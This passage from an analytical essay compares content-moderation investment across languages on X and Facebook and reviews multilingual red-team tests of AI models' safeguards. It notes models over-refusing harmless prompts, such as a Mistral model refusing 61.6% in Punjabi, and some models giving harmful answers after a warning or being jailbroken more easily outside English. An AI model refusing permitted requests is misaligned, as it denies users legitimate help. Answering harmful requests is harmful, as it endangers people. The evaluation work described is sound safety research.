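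Money is a better explanation. X describes its safety measures as "proportional to X's capacity", and it cut around 80% of its staff in 2022, according to Social Media Today. Its moderation team then fell from 2,294 people in its first DSA report to 1,849 and later to 1,275.

Even on a tight budget, a company can choose how to divide its moderators among languages. In 2024, 88% of X's moderators had English as their primary language. If X had replaced 100 of them with Italian speakers, the English team would have shrunk by 9%, and Italian would have risen from about 0.5% of the English allocation to more than half. Unless Italian speakers cost far more to employ, X could have afforded a more even split.

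The Commission also scrutinised X, fining it €120 million under the DSA in December 2025, as Tonneau, Thurgood, Liu and colleagues (2026) record in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. Google may still have more reason to staff small languages. The DSA caps fines at 6% of worldwide turnover, so Google could lose far more money for the same breach (a larger C in the earlier model), while a Bulgarian moderator costs both companies about the same (a similar K). However, Google's larger revenue would also make a safeguard easier to afford even without the threat of a fine.

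The differences between languages on X give the scrutiny explanation more support. Spanish has plenty of digital text and many speakers, so neither scarce data nor fixed costs can explain its 7%. German did better than English, and Germany had an unusual history of enforcement. A German law in force from October 2017 allowed fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures by social networks, until the DSA largely replaced it in 2024. But Germany is also a rich advertising market, and most Spanish speakers live in poorer countries, so revenue predicts the same ranking.

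Publicity alone seems to have achieved little. After X's first report in 2023, Zhong's *Report shows that Twitter only has a handful of moderators* drew attention to the company's 81 German-speaking, 52 French-speaking, 20 Spanish-speaking and 2 Italian-speaking moderators. A year later, the number of French speakers had risen to 67, but German speakers had fallen to 69, Spanish to 15 and Italian to 1. This is compatible with the scrutiny explanation, because a company has little reason to improve an embarrassing number that carries no penalty.

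Moderator counts by language do little more to separate the effects of scrutiny from those of revenue, because a platform reports one figure for French whether its moderators are reviewing posts from Paris or Abidjan. Facebook's internal figures on spending by country come closer to the needed comparison between countries.

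## What internal documents and independent reviews show about platforms

In 2021 Frances Haugen, who had worked on misinformation at Facebook, gave the US Securities and Exchange Commission thousands of pages of the company's internal research, strategy memos and staff discussions. Her lawyers sent redacted copies to Congress. A group of 17 American news organisations obtained these copies and reported on them that October as the Facebook Papers. Internal memos sometimes record why a company acted as it did, which moderator counts do not show.

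### Spending and country tiers

In 2020, 84% of Facebook's effort against misinformation went to the United States and 16% to the rest of the world, including India, France and Italy, according to an internal summary described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power* (2021). *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) puts the US share at 87% of the misinformation budget and Americans at 10% of users. *Digital Directions* (National Endowment for Democracy, 2021) cites a report that 13% of staff hours went to countries outside the United States. The 87% and 13% figures probably describe the same split, although one refers to budget and the other to staff hours.

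If Americans made up a tenth of Facebook's users, the company spent about 47 times as much per user in the United States as elsewhere, based on the lower figure, and about 60 times as much based on the higher one.

Revenue doesn't explain a gap that wide. The Logic's *The Facebook Papers show just how big it’s become* (2021) reports that the United States and Canada together produced nearly half of Facebook's revenue in the second quarter of 2021. If Facebook had divided its effort in proportion to revenue, the United States would have received less than half. It received 84%, which is more than five times as much effort per dollar of revenue as the rest of the world got. Congress and the national press also followed misinformation most closely when it affected American users, so scrutiny fits the figure better than revenue does. But the figure covers one type of harm in a presidential election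 year, and it would overstate the American share if it left out the independent fact-checkers Facebook worked with abroad.

Facebook also ranked countries explicitly. At the end of 2019, its harm-prevention staff met to plan for coming elections and sorted countries into four tiers, according to *The tier list* in the technology newsletter Platformer.

| Tier | Countries | Election protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
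| Zero | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" that monitored the platform continuously, dashboards, and alerts to election officials |
| One | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Similar, but with fewer resources for enforcing the rules and for alerts outside the election period |
| Two | 22 other countries | No war rooms |
| Three | All others | Facebook reviewed election material only if moderators escalated it |

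No single explanation accounts for this list. India, Brazil and Indonesia have huge numbers of users, while the United States, Germany and Italy are rich advertising markets. Iran is harder to explain commercially because of sanctions, but Iranian influence campaigns were a major concern in Washington. Myanmar was in neither of the top two tiers, even though it was due to hold a general election in 2020. Facebook did, however, have a separate programme for countries at risk of violence.

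A high rank didn't guarantee that a country got basic tools. India was in tier zero and had more Facebook users than any other country, yet staff who studied anti-Muslim networks there wrote that "our lack of Hindi and Bengali classifiers" meant Facebook never flagged much of the content. PBS's *Facebook has struggled to curb divisive content in India* reports that the company had identified both languages as priorities for automated detection. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, so a small audience or high fixed costs per user can't explain the delay.

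The same staff had not proposed penalties for a Hindu nationalist organisation with ties to the government, "given political sensitivities". According to the Inquirer's summary, a personal decision by Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, led to a crackdown on dissent in Vietnam. A government with leverage over a platform can therefore make minorities and critics less safe, so scrutiny improves a safeguard only if the people applying the pressure want the safeguard to work.

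Facebook's spokeswoman Dani Lever said the critical findings came from "selected documents that are mischaracterized and devoid of any context". Two of the company's directors, Sissons and Isaac (2021), gave a fuller answer in a post titled *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk*. They wrote that Facebook reassessed every six months which countries faced the highest risk of violence, using its own data and more than 60 other sources. It considered local history, current events and how central its apps were to life in each country. Its moderators covered more than 70 languages, and it had added 12 that year, including Haitian Creole and Kinyarwanda. Sissons also told Platformer that the approach followed UN principles on business and human rights, which ask companies to consider how severe a harm is, how many people it affects and whether they can remedy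 it.

That is a reasonable defence of ranking countries, and it resembles the risk-based rule that Mukherjee and Mathew propose. It doesn't explain why countries at the top of the risk ranking still lacked tools. Facebook had no misinformation classifiers for Myanmar, Pakistan or Ethiopia, all of which it had placed in its highest risk category in 2020. By that December, it had managed to place language experts in six of ten "tier one" countries and in no "tier two" countries. (These tiers seem to come from a different list, because the election ranking had only five countries in tier one.)

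Some memos mention money directly. According to an internal note from May 2019, Facebook was "clearly running ahead" of its budget for outsourced review and would have to cut capacity. The company planned to make hate speech harder to report, and to close some reports automatically if few people had seen the post or the problem wasn't severe. The note also cited efficiency, since reviewers found no violation in 75% of hate speech reports and could use that time to look for worse content. But a rule that favours widely seen posts will tend to neglect small languages, whose posts have fewer potential readers.

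### Myanmar from the first warnings to the hiring

In 2012 only about 1% of people in Myanmar used the internet. After the government opened the phone market in 2013, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and phone companies let customers use Facebook without paying for data. Facebook became the only part of the internet that many people used.

*Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Reuters, 2018) dates the first warnings to November 2013, when the film-maker Aela Callan met a Facebook vice-president to describe hate speech against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. He introduced her to several colleagues, but she said none of them could deal with the problem. During 2014 Matt Schissler, a doctoral student, gave Facebook officials specific examples, including a Burmese page whose name included a promise to "genocide all of the Muslims". Facebook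 removed that page, but its only Burmese-speaking reviewer at the time was a contractor in Dublin.

In July 2014 riots broke out in Mandalay after a false rumour that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook and elsewhere. Two men died, and the government briefly blocked Facebook. Chris Tun, a consultant who contacted the company on the government's behalf, eventually arranged meetings at which Facebook promised to act on false stories that officials reported by email. Tun said the officials had to translate the posts into English first. In 2015 Schissler and David Madden, who ran a technology hub in Yangon, each gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters about the danger. Facebook still had only about four Burmese-speaking reviewers.

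Ignorance might excuse Facebook's neglect in 2012, but it hardly excuses the company's neglect after these meetings. The people who warned Facebook had good information but no way to penalize it for ignoring them.

In 2017 a military campaign of killing, rape and arson drove about 700,000 Rohingya out of Myanmar. Outside pressure on Facebook then rose quickly. In March 2018 the chairman of the UN fact-finding mission told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in the crisis (Reuters, *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis*, 2018). Zuckerberg credited Facebook's systems with catching inflammatory messages in Myanmar. Six local groups replied, "We believe your system, in this case, was us", and he apologised. In April he promised US senators that Facebook would hire dozens more Burmese speakers.

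By June about 60 people in Kuala Lumpur were reviewing content from Myanmar, where Facebook had 18 million users. In August Reuters reported that more than 1,000 attacks on Muslims were still on the platform, some of them six years old. On the day the investigation appeared, Facebook conceded in a statement quoted by Global Voices that it had been "too slow".

The UN mission reported to the Human Rights Council later that month. It criticised Facebook's response and regretted that the company could not provide data on hate speech by country, which was needed to judge whether that response was adequate. The mission called for an independent examination of how far posts had led to attacks and discrimination, but did not itself find that Facebook had caused the violence.

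Facebook (2018) announced in November that it had hired 99 of a planned 100 native speakers to review content. It also published an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR, which concluded that Facebook had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. Warofka (2018) accepted this conclusion on the company's behalf in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*.

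Between 2015 and late 2018, the number of Facebook users in Myanmar grew about two and a half times, while the number of Burmese-speaking reviewers grew about 25 times, so growth in the audience explains little of the hiring. Cost doesn't explain the earlier delay well either. Reuters reported that reviewers in Kuala Lumpur earned $850 to $1,000 a month, so wages for 99 of them would come to at most $1.2 million a year, or about seven cents per user. Even if the contractor charged five times that, the bill would have been about 0.04% of Facebook's 2017 profit. Facebook's systems did struggle with the way Burmese fonts appeared on screen, which held back automated detection, but that was a reason to hire more reviewers.

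The timing supports the scrutiny explanation. A company that simply cared about harm might also have hired rapidly in 2018, because the worst violence came close to the scandal, but it would probably have hired more than a handful of people after the deadly riots of 2014.

The new reviewers seem to have helped. Devex's *Why Facebook needs more than technical fixes in Myanmar and beyond* reports that Facebook found 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar in late 2017 before any user reported it, and 63% in the third quarter of 2018. Facebook was relying less on users, but these percentages leave out hate speech that nobody caught. In the UK Parliament's *Consideration of government’s draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), Haugen explained that Facebook's automated systems found about 97% of the hate speech it removed worldwide, but internal estimates suggested that it removed only 3% to 5%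 of all hate speech on the platform.

### Ethiopia

Facebook recognised the danger in Ethiopia much earlier. It moved the country into its highest risk category in 2019, about a year before war broke out in the northern region of Tigray, according to *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* (Ndegwa and Smith, 2021), a post by two of the company's directors. Fewer than 10% of Ethiopians used Facebook, so a ranking based only on user numbers would have put the country much lower.

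Platformer found that Ethiopia had lacked classifiers for both hate speech and misinformation. According to an internal note, building hate speech classifiers and improving enforcement typically took a year after Facebook made a country a priority. The note recommended starting with places where violence was continuing. Work begun promptly in 2019 might therefore have been ready when the war started. Facebook later automated hate speech detection in Amharic and Oromo, and had it in place by October 2021. It also had human reviewers for Somali and Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, but Ndegwa and Smith mentioned no automated detection for either.

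They reported that Facebook had acted on more than 92,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia between May and October 2021, and had found about 98% of them before users complained. As in Myanmar, that percentage leaves out the hate speech Facebook missed. *Digital Directions* noted that, according to the researcher Berhan Taye, Facebook had left up much of the problematic content that she and a team of volunteers had flagged. Outsiders who want a more systematic check have to run their own tests, for example by submitting harmful advertisements to see whether Facebook approves them.

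Ethiopia still had better protection than Myanmar did in 2015. Facebook could read the four languages it considered most important to the conflict, and it consulted more than 50 local partners and independent experts about dangerous false claims. In the year to November 2021, it expanded its list of banned slurs and, as the situation deteriorated, temporarily tightened its rules on calling people spies or traitors. Shortly before Ndegwa and Smith wrote that November, it also let users lock their profiles. Facebook introduced the profile lock at a dangerous point in the war, but also within weeks of the Facebook Papers, so we can't tell from the timing which of the two prompted it.

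In both countries, a war or massacre made the gaps visible. Gaps elsewhere may have attracted less notice. CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed* reports that in January 2021, months before the Taliban took over Afghanistan, Facebook had translated only a few of its hate speech reporting categories into Pashto, one of the country's main languages.

### Arabic and Hebrew

In 2022 BSR carried out a similar review for Meta (formerly Facebook) of the company's effects on human rights in Israel and Palestine. BSR found that Meta had removed too many Arabic posts and too few Hebrew ones, partly because it had no Hebrew classifier.

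Scrutiny alone does not easily explain the Hebrew gap. Israel is wealthy, with strong courts and an active press, and Facebook had put it in tier one for elections. But Hebrew has only about nine million speakers, so the fixed cost of a classifier may have mattered more than revenue or outside attention.

Facebook's tools for detecting terrorist content in Arabic misclassified posts 77% of the time in the Middle East and North Africa, according to an internal document cited in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*. In one case, the company wrongly treated a broadcaster's criticism of a cleric as promoting terrorism. TIME reported that Facebook also mistakenly banned a hashtag about the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem.

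Scrutiny may have contributed to these errors. Governments press platforms hard to remove terrorist material, while a Palestinian whose harmless post is removed can usually do little about it. Platforms therefore have a reason to remove anything doubtful. If outsiders penalise only missed violations, more scrutiny can lead to more over-blocking, especially in a language where the classifier is poor.

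### Four languages and a survey of translated posts

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Content Moderation in the Global South* is based on 18 months of research into moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. It draws on interviews with users, moderators, activists and company representatives, and on a survey of more than 560 frequent social media users. Such a sample can show how moderation is organised but not how often it fails.

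Companies often gave moderators from one country posts from across their region, including posts in dialects they didn't speak well, and this led to many mistakes. A company can therefore report that it has Arabic-speaking moderators while a Moroccan user's post goes to somebody who misunderstands it. Many moderators also described long hours, low pay and little psychological support. Some Quechua speakers deliberately posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because they had found that platforms often left it unmoderated. Other Quechua speakers worried that their posts would be wrongly removed.

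JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators to content in their native language, and its users were largely satisfied. Larger global platforms often don't do this, although they also have far more languages to cover.

Shahid and colleagues interviewed 22 AI researchers and practitioners who work on the same four languages, including four who worked in trust and safety at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. One participant who worked at a technology company recalled that a former employer's safety team had prioritized the United States because most revenue came from outside the Global South, and added that Europe mattered too and had strong regulation. This is a rare first-hand account of motive, but it comes from one anonymous person and doesn't separate the influence of revenue from that of regulation.

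The interviews also support the scarce-data explanation. Software that reduces words to their roots turned a Tamil word common in sexual harassment into the word for "sprout", so a classifier missed it. Abusive language also changes. In Kenya, people used a word for "spots" to spread hatred during the 2007–08 election, but by the 2022 election they had adopted a phrase from a popular song.

Companies control much of the data that could help improve moderation. Researchers said that new restrictions by Meta, X and Reddit had made it harder to collect posts, and that TikTok gave research access only to people in the United States and Europe. These restrictions reduce scrutiny as well as the supply of training data. For example, a Kenyan researcher who can't collect posts has trouble proving that moderation in Swahili is failing.

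*Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* gives examples of what can go wrong when English speakers judge translated Mandarin posts. Its survey tested four posts from a leaked Facebook document, which also contained the machine translations Facebook had used. An insult that meant roughly "go die" was translated as "Monkey". People in the United States judged the translations, and Mandarin speakers in Taiwan judged the originals. The researchers also included five harmless posts and excluded anyone who objected to more than one of them, which left 175 English-language and 88 Mandarin-language respondents.

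The groups differed significantly on three of the four posts. Mandarin speakers objected more often to two of these, including the death wish. English speakers objected more often to the third, which the software had translated as "Die loyal fans". Translation can therefore lead reviewers to miss an attack or see one that isn't there.

The experiment is small, however, and it doesn't separate the effects of bad translation from cultural differences. Americans and Taiwanese people may disagree about what is offensive even when they understand a post equally well. The researchers had written accurate English translations but didn't show them to respondents, and a third group that read them would have helped to separate the two effects. Respondents were also ordinary users, while professional reviewers have detailed rules and can often see the surrounding conversation. Machine translation has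 improved greatly since Facebook produced these examples, so the size of the effect is probably out of date.

### What leaked documents can prove

Haugen chose which documents to copy, and she wanted regulators to act. Platformer's author, who had access to the documents, worried about serving her campaign and noted that reporters tended to read them as confirming what they already believed. Most of the documents also came from employees whose job was to reduce harm. An employee asking for a bigger budget has a reason to stress what is missing, and one who finds a gap may not know that another team is already fixing it.

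Haugen may have copied the worst cases, so the documents can't establish how often Facebook rejected requests for safety staff. But one authentic list is enough to prove that Facebook sorted countries into tiers, and Facebook defended the practice instead of denying it. Outsiders can also check the press accounts to some extent, because Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues later began publishing the documents in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*.

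Motive is harder to prove, because the May 2019 note shows that a budget limited human review but not why executives set it at that level. Haugen told the UK Parliament that people inside Facebook saw safety as a "cost centre", and that when she said important teams were understaffed, she was told that Facebook achieved great things with few resources. She also said that Twitter behaved better because outsiders could analyse its public posts and the company knew they were watching. This closely matches the scrutiny explanation, but it was her opinion of a rival company.

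The leak also came from only one company. Platformer wrote that Facebook probably spent more on safety than any of its peers, so other platforms may have had wider gaps that no employee has exposed.

### Changes since the leak

According to the documents, Facebook needed a year to build a classifier for each new priority. Meta's newer AI systems remove that constraint if they cover as many languages as the company claims. The documents are at least five years old, so they are better evidence of how Facebook made decisions than of how well it protects Ethiopians today.

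The American advantage in protection against misinformation has also partly reversed. In April 2025, Meta's *How fact-checking works* said that the company would end independent fact-checking in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, in which users add context to posts. Meta still used independent fact-checkers elsewhere. American conservatives had complained for years before the decision that fact-checkers were biased against them, so in this case scrutiny from powerful outsiders helped remove a safeguard. Meta planned to extend Community Notes to other countries after improving it in the United States.

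## Controlled tests of AI models in many languages

Anyone who can use an AI model can test its safeguards without waiting for a leak. Researchers write a set of harmful requests, translate them, and send every version to the same model. People or another language model, called a model judge, then grade the answers. The failure rate is the share of requests that get a harmful answer, or 100% minus the harmless response rate. If a model fails on 5% of requests in English and 15% in Swahili, the safety gap is ten percentage points.

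Controlled tests avoid some of the complications in the evidence from social media. The same model answers every request through the same interface, so local law, staffing and geoblocking can't explain a difference between languages. The tests alone can't show whether a gap comes from scarce text, a small market or a lack of scrutiny, because English has the advantage on all three. But researchers can use them to measure the gap and check whether English speakers always fare better.

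Early research suggested that AI safeguards were weaker outside English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, trace this expectation to several papers first released in October 2023. One introduced XSafety, a set of about 2,800 requests in each of ten languages, and found the chatbots of the time much less safe outside English. Another introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 requests in ten languages, and found the most failures in low-resource languages such as Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. The models tested in those papers are long obsolete, but researchers still use both sets of requests.

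### The joint test by government institutes

Government AI institutes from eight countries and the European Union jointly tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download, in several languages and published the results in January 2026. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translations into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, though some languages got only part of the set. They reported each model's results without naming the model.

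Annotators working in each language judged whether the answers were acceptable. Model A gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average, and Model B 73.7%. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, but their scores in every language were within about 10 to 15% of their English scores. The choice of model therefore mattered about as much as the choice of language. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories.

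Both models were weakest against jailbreaking, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. Japanese and Korean have plenty of digital text and wealthy speakers, so scarce data and low revenue are poor explanations for the results in those two languages. However, one of the models officially supports only English.

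Models A and B did worse on privacy in English than in other languages. Model A scored about 8% lower in English than in its best other language, and Model B scored about 14% lower. Picking the best of nine languages exaggerates the difference, since one is likely to do well by chance. Still, English-speaking users were not the best protected on privacy. A common failure in English was to warn that a request might be illegal and then answer it anyway.

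Vij and colleagues call these findings indicative. The results come from one run per language, although repeat runs in English and Japanese were reasonably consistent. Answers also had to be relevant to count as acceptable, so a model could lose points for weak language skills rather than weak safety. For example, one Telugu answer drifted into English and invented a biography, which made it useless but not obviously dangerous.

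### Separating the causes of a failure

The joint test covered two models, both released in 2024. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a much larger study, in which they tried to work out why models fail as well as how often. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI (the developer of Grok) and DeepSeek on MultiJail's requests. They ran most models at four settings of randomness, for a total of 61 configurations, and sent every request ten times in each configuration, which produced about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 acted as the judge and scored each response from 1 (a full violation) to 5 (a clear refusal). The researchers counted scores of 4 and 5 as safe.

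They analysed the scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the models are the students, and their ability is how safe they are:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language.
- β is the difficulty of the request in English.
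- γ is the extra difficulty that the language adds to every request.
- τ is the extra difficulty of this particular request in this particular language.
- α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.
- σ turns the result into a probability, with σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x).

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. The following example uses invented values and sets α to 1.

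| Invented case | Model (θ + δ) | Request (β + γ + τ) | Difference | Chance of a safe answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 2.0 + 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Swahili, ordinary request | 2.0 − 0.3 | 0 + 0.5 + 0 | 1.2 | 77% |
| Swahili, request with a large gap of its own | 2.0 − 0.3 | 0 + 0.5 + 2.2 | −1.0 | 27% |

In the middle row, the model is slightly worse in Swahili than in English, and Swahili is slightly harder for every model. In the bottom row, most of the problem comes from something about the request itself. An ordinary failure rate would combine these cases, although they call for different remedies. A developer could respond to a low δ with more safety training in Swahili. If τ is high, the developer has reason to check the request first, because the translation may be wrong.

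The data alone can't cleanly separate γ from τ. If every request seems harder in Bengali, the language may be hard, or each request may have its own problem in that language. Zhang and colleagues therefore used 40 requests that behaved similarly in all ten languages as fixed points. They also assumed that most values of τ were close to zero unless there was strong evidence otherwise. The estimates stayed consistent when they split the data in half, but they chose the fixed points by their own rule of thumb.

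Large gaps specific to individual requests were most common in the languages with the least text. After adjusting for each language's general difficulty, 44% of requests were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Models also answered less consistently in low-resource languages, sometimes refusing a request on one attempt and answering it on the next. A test that sends each request only once can easily miss such failures.

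However, language alone predicted very little about whether a response would be safe. Zhang and colleagues measured how often they could rank a randomly chosen safe response above a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Knowing only the language raised this to 53%, knowing only the model raised it to 70%, and using the full formula raised it to 94%. Across these 16 models, the risk of a harmful answer depended far more on the model and the request than on the language.

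### Models that are less safe in English

GPT and Claude models were mostly safer in English, as expected from earlier research, and GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Grok showed the opposite pattern, failing on 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. Most of the difference came from the versions that answer without reasoning first, which failed on 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The reasoning versions failed on 10.0% and 6.8%.

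| Model family | Range of failure rates, all languages combined | Configurations least safe in English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English. That overstates the number of independent cases, because different settings of the same model behave similarly. When each model is counted once, 6 of 16 were least safe in English.

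A model might look safe in Bengali only because it doesn't understand the question. To check this, Zhang and colleagues used another model, GPT-4.1 mini, to look for responses that showed Grok hadn't understood, such as a request for a translation. They removed these and any responses that xAI's systems had blocked, then recalculated the failure rates. Javanese had the most responses showing a lack of understanding, about 4%, and its failure rate rose from 15.4% to 16.1%. The failure rate in English was still six to ten percentage points higher than in the three low-resource languages in the check. The researchers also read 300 pairs of requests and responses from models that were least safe in English. They typically found a detailed harmful answer in English and a short refusal in the other language.

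The check counts every refusal as genuine, so a model that half understood a Javanese request, noticed an alarming word and refused would pass. Refusing is still safe if the request is harmful, but a model that reacts this way would also refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words.

Another possible explanation is that MultiJail's requests work better in English because people wrote them in English. Zhang and colleagues doubt this, partly because all the models saw the same requests and only some model families did worse in English. They also repeated the experiment on part of XSafety, where 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English.

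The same number of configurations were least safe in English on XSafety as on MultiJail, but this match is less reassuring than it looks because the configurations were different. Eight Grok configurations were least safe in English on MultiJail but not on XSafety. Eight GPT configurations, two thirds of those tested, were least safe in English on XSafety, compared with none on MultiJail. Some of this difference may arise because the XSafety test sent each request only once. But it seems that whether a model is safer in English can depend on which questions researchers ask.

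The study also mostly tests small, cheap models such as GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash. Many companies build products on models like these, so the results matter, but they may not apply to larger models.

### Twelve South Asian languages

The joint test and MultiJail use few South Asian languages. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in twelve of them, spoken by more than 1.2 billion people: Hindi, Bengali, Odia, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Gujarati, Punjabi, Nepali and Urdu. The 500 prompts in each language deal with local subjects such as caste, religious provocation and health rumours, and include 125 harmless questions for comparison. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

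For a given model and prompt, all translations received the same label in only 12.8% of cases. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that safety training does not transfer reliably between languages. The figure makes the problem look worse than it is, for two reasons.

Requiring all twelve languages to agree is a very strict standard. If each translation independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all twelve would agree only about 12% of the time (0.84 to the twelfth power). Pattnayak and Chowdhuri separately report that the models were 58% to 85% consistent across languages, but they don't explain how those figures fit with the 12.8%.

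A change of label also does not always mean a change in safety. The definition of a safe answer included a clear and appropriate refusal, but refusals also had their own label. If a model politely declined the same request in Hindi and Tamil, the judge might label one answer safe and the other a refusal.

Models still behaved differently across languages. They gave more safe answers in Hindi and Marathi, and more refusals and ambiguous answers in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi. They sometimes refused a large share of harmless prompts, with one Mistral model refusing 61.6% of them in Punjabi.

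The rate of unsafe answers varied even more between models than between languages. Grok-3 gave unsafe answers to 1% of prompts, GPT-4o mini to 21% and Qwen 1.5, an old and small Chinese model, to 50%. Grok-3 was also the most consistent across languages. Later Grok models were the least safe in the study by Zhang and colleagues, so a developer's reputation is a poor guide to how its next model will do on a different test.

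### Bad translations and unreliable judges

A bad translation can make a model look unsafe. In the Bengali version of MultiJail, a request for help stealing a car was mistranslated as a question about warming one up. Answering that question is harmless, but the answer may still be scored as a safety failure. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the raters found noticeable problems in 11% of them.

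These errors barely affect the averages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, the gap specific to a request and language. But the errors can distort conclusions drawn from the extreme cases. Zhang and colleagues found that the largest gaps clustered in physical crimes, with theft at the top. At least eight of the 18 theft cases among the hundred largest gaps come from the car request. Without those eight, the average gap for theft falls from 4.0 to about 2.1, below most other types of harm.

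Even a perfect translation may not mean the same thing everywhere. One prompt in the joint test asked for help infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping there would be harmless. Some MultiJail requests mention the FBI or US Social Security numbers, which may sound less alarming in Thai or Bengali than in English.

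Some of the test requests aren't harmful in any language. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how dangerous MultiJail's 315 English requests looked, and it rated 45 of them mostly harmless. One asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details, and a model that refuses to answer it is counted as safe.

Model judges also make errors, and make more in some languages than in others. In the joint test, the judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The disagreement in Japanese was larger than the gap between languages that the institutes were trying to measure. The institutes based their main results on the human labels, but most researchers can't afford human labels for a million responses.

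The judge most often missed harm in answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on another person's hair. The answer explained some practical requirements and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted it as factual and suitably cautious, while the human annotator thought it encouraged the user.

Zhang and colleagues got better results from their judge, which agreed with two human evaluators on 93% and 97% of a sample of 300 responses. However, both evaluators were among the study's authors. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but the evaluators relied on Google Translate for the other non-English languages. The choice of judge also changed the scores. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded GPT-4o mini's answers, the failure rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. Three model judges disagreed on 16% of responses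 in Javanese and 9.5% in English.

Errors of this size could explain a gap of one or two percentage points between languages, but Grok's gap of nearly ten points is too large to dismiss as error.

Human graders aren't perfectly consistent either. In IndicSafe, GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.67.

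### What developers report about their own models

Developers could settle many of these questions, since they can test their newest models before anyone else. Their published results have improved but still leave out most of the detail about individual languages.

In August 2025, Anthropic ran its abridged safety tests for Claude Opus 4.1 in English only. By September 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.1, it was testing in seven languages and pooling the results. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 failed on 0.47% of harmful requests. If each language had the same number of requests, the failure rates of any two languages could differ by at most about 3.3 percentage points, and only if every failure happened in one language.

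The gap could be much larger on the bare API, where the model failed on 5.33% of requests. Over-blocking is easier to rule out there, because a pooled refusal rate of zero means the rate was zero in every language.

Anthropic says its grading is deliberately strict. It counts an answer as harmful if the model discourages drug use but then gives procedural detail, while the judge in the joint test often passed similar answers. Failure rates from different tests therefore can't be compared directly, and Fable 5.1's 5.33% failure rate doesn't mean it is less safe than the DeepSeek model that failed on 3% of MultiJail.

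Anthropic's seven languages all have many millions of speakers and more digital text than Javanese. The list therefore leaves out the kind of language in which GPT models did worst on MultiJail. Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that "output quality varies by language".

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that other developers can use as classifiers, in 14 languages. The test, published in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, consists of general-knowledge exam questions, and OpenAI notes that it does not directly assess how well the models classify content. A classifier could answer a chemistry question correctly in Swahili and still miss a threat written in Swahili slang.

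Outside researchers have tested some of the larger models. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) includes tests in 18 languages, more than twice as many as Anthropic uses. Zhang and colleagues compared Google's smaller models across languages, and English was not the least safe language for any Gemini configuration on MultiJail.

### How well scrutiny fits the results

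If scrutiny of each language determined how safe a model was in it, every American developer's models should be safest in English. GPT and Gemini models are safest in English on MultiJail, but Grok isn't, and most GPT configurations aren't on XSafety. The English advantage is common but far from universal, and it is usually smaller than the difference in safety between models from careful and careless developers.

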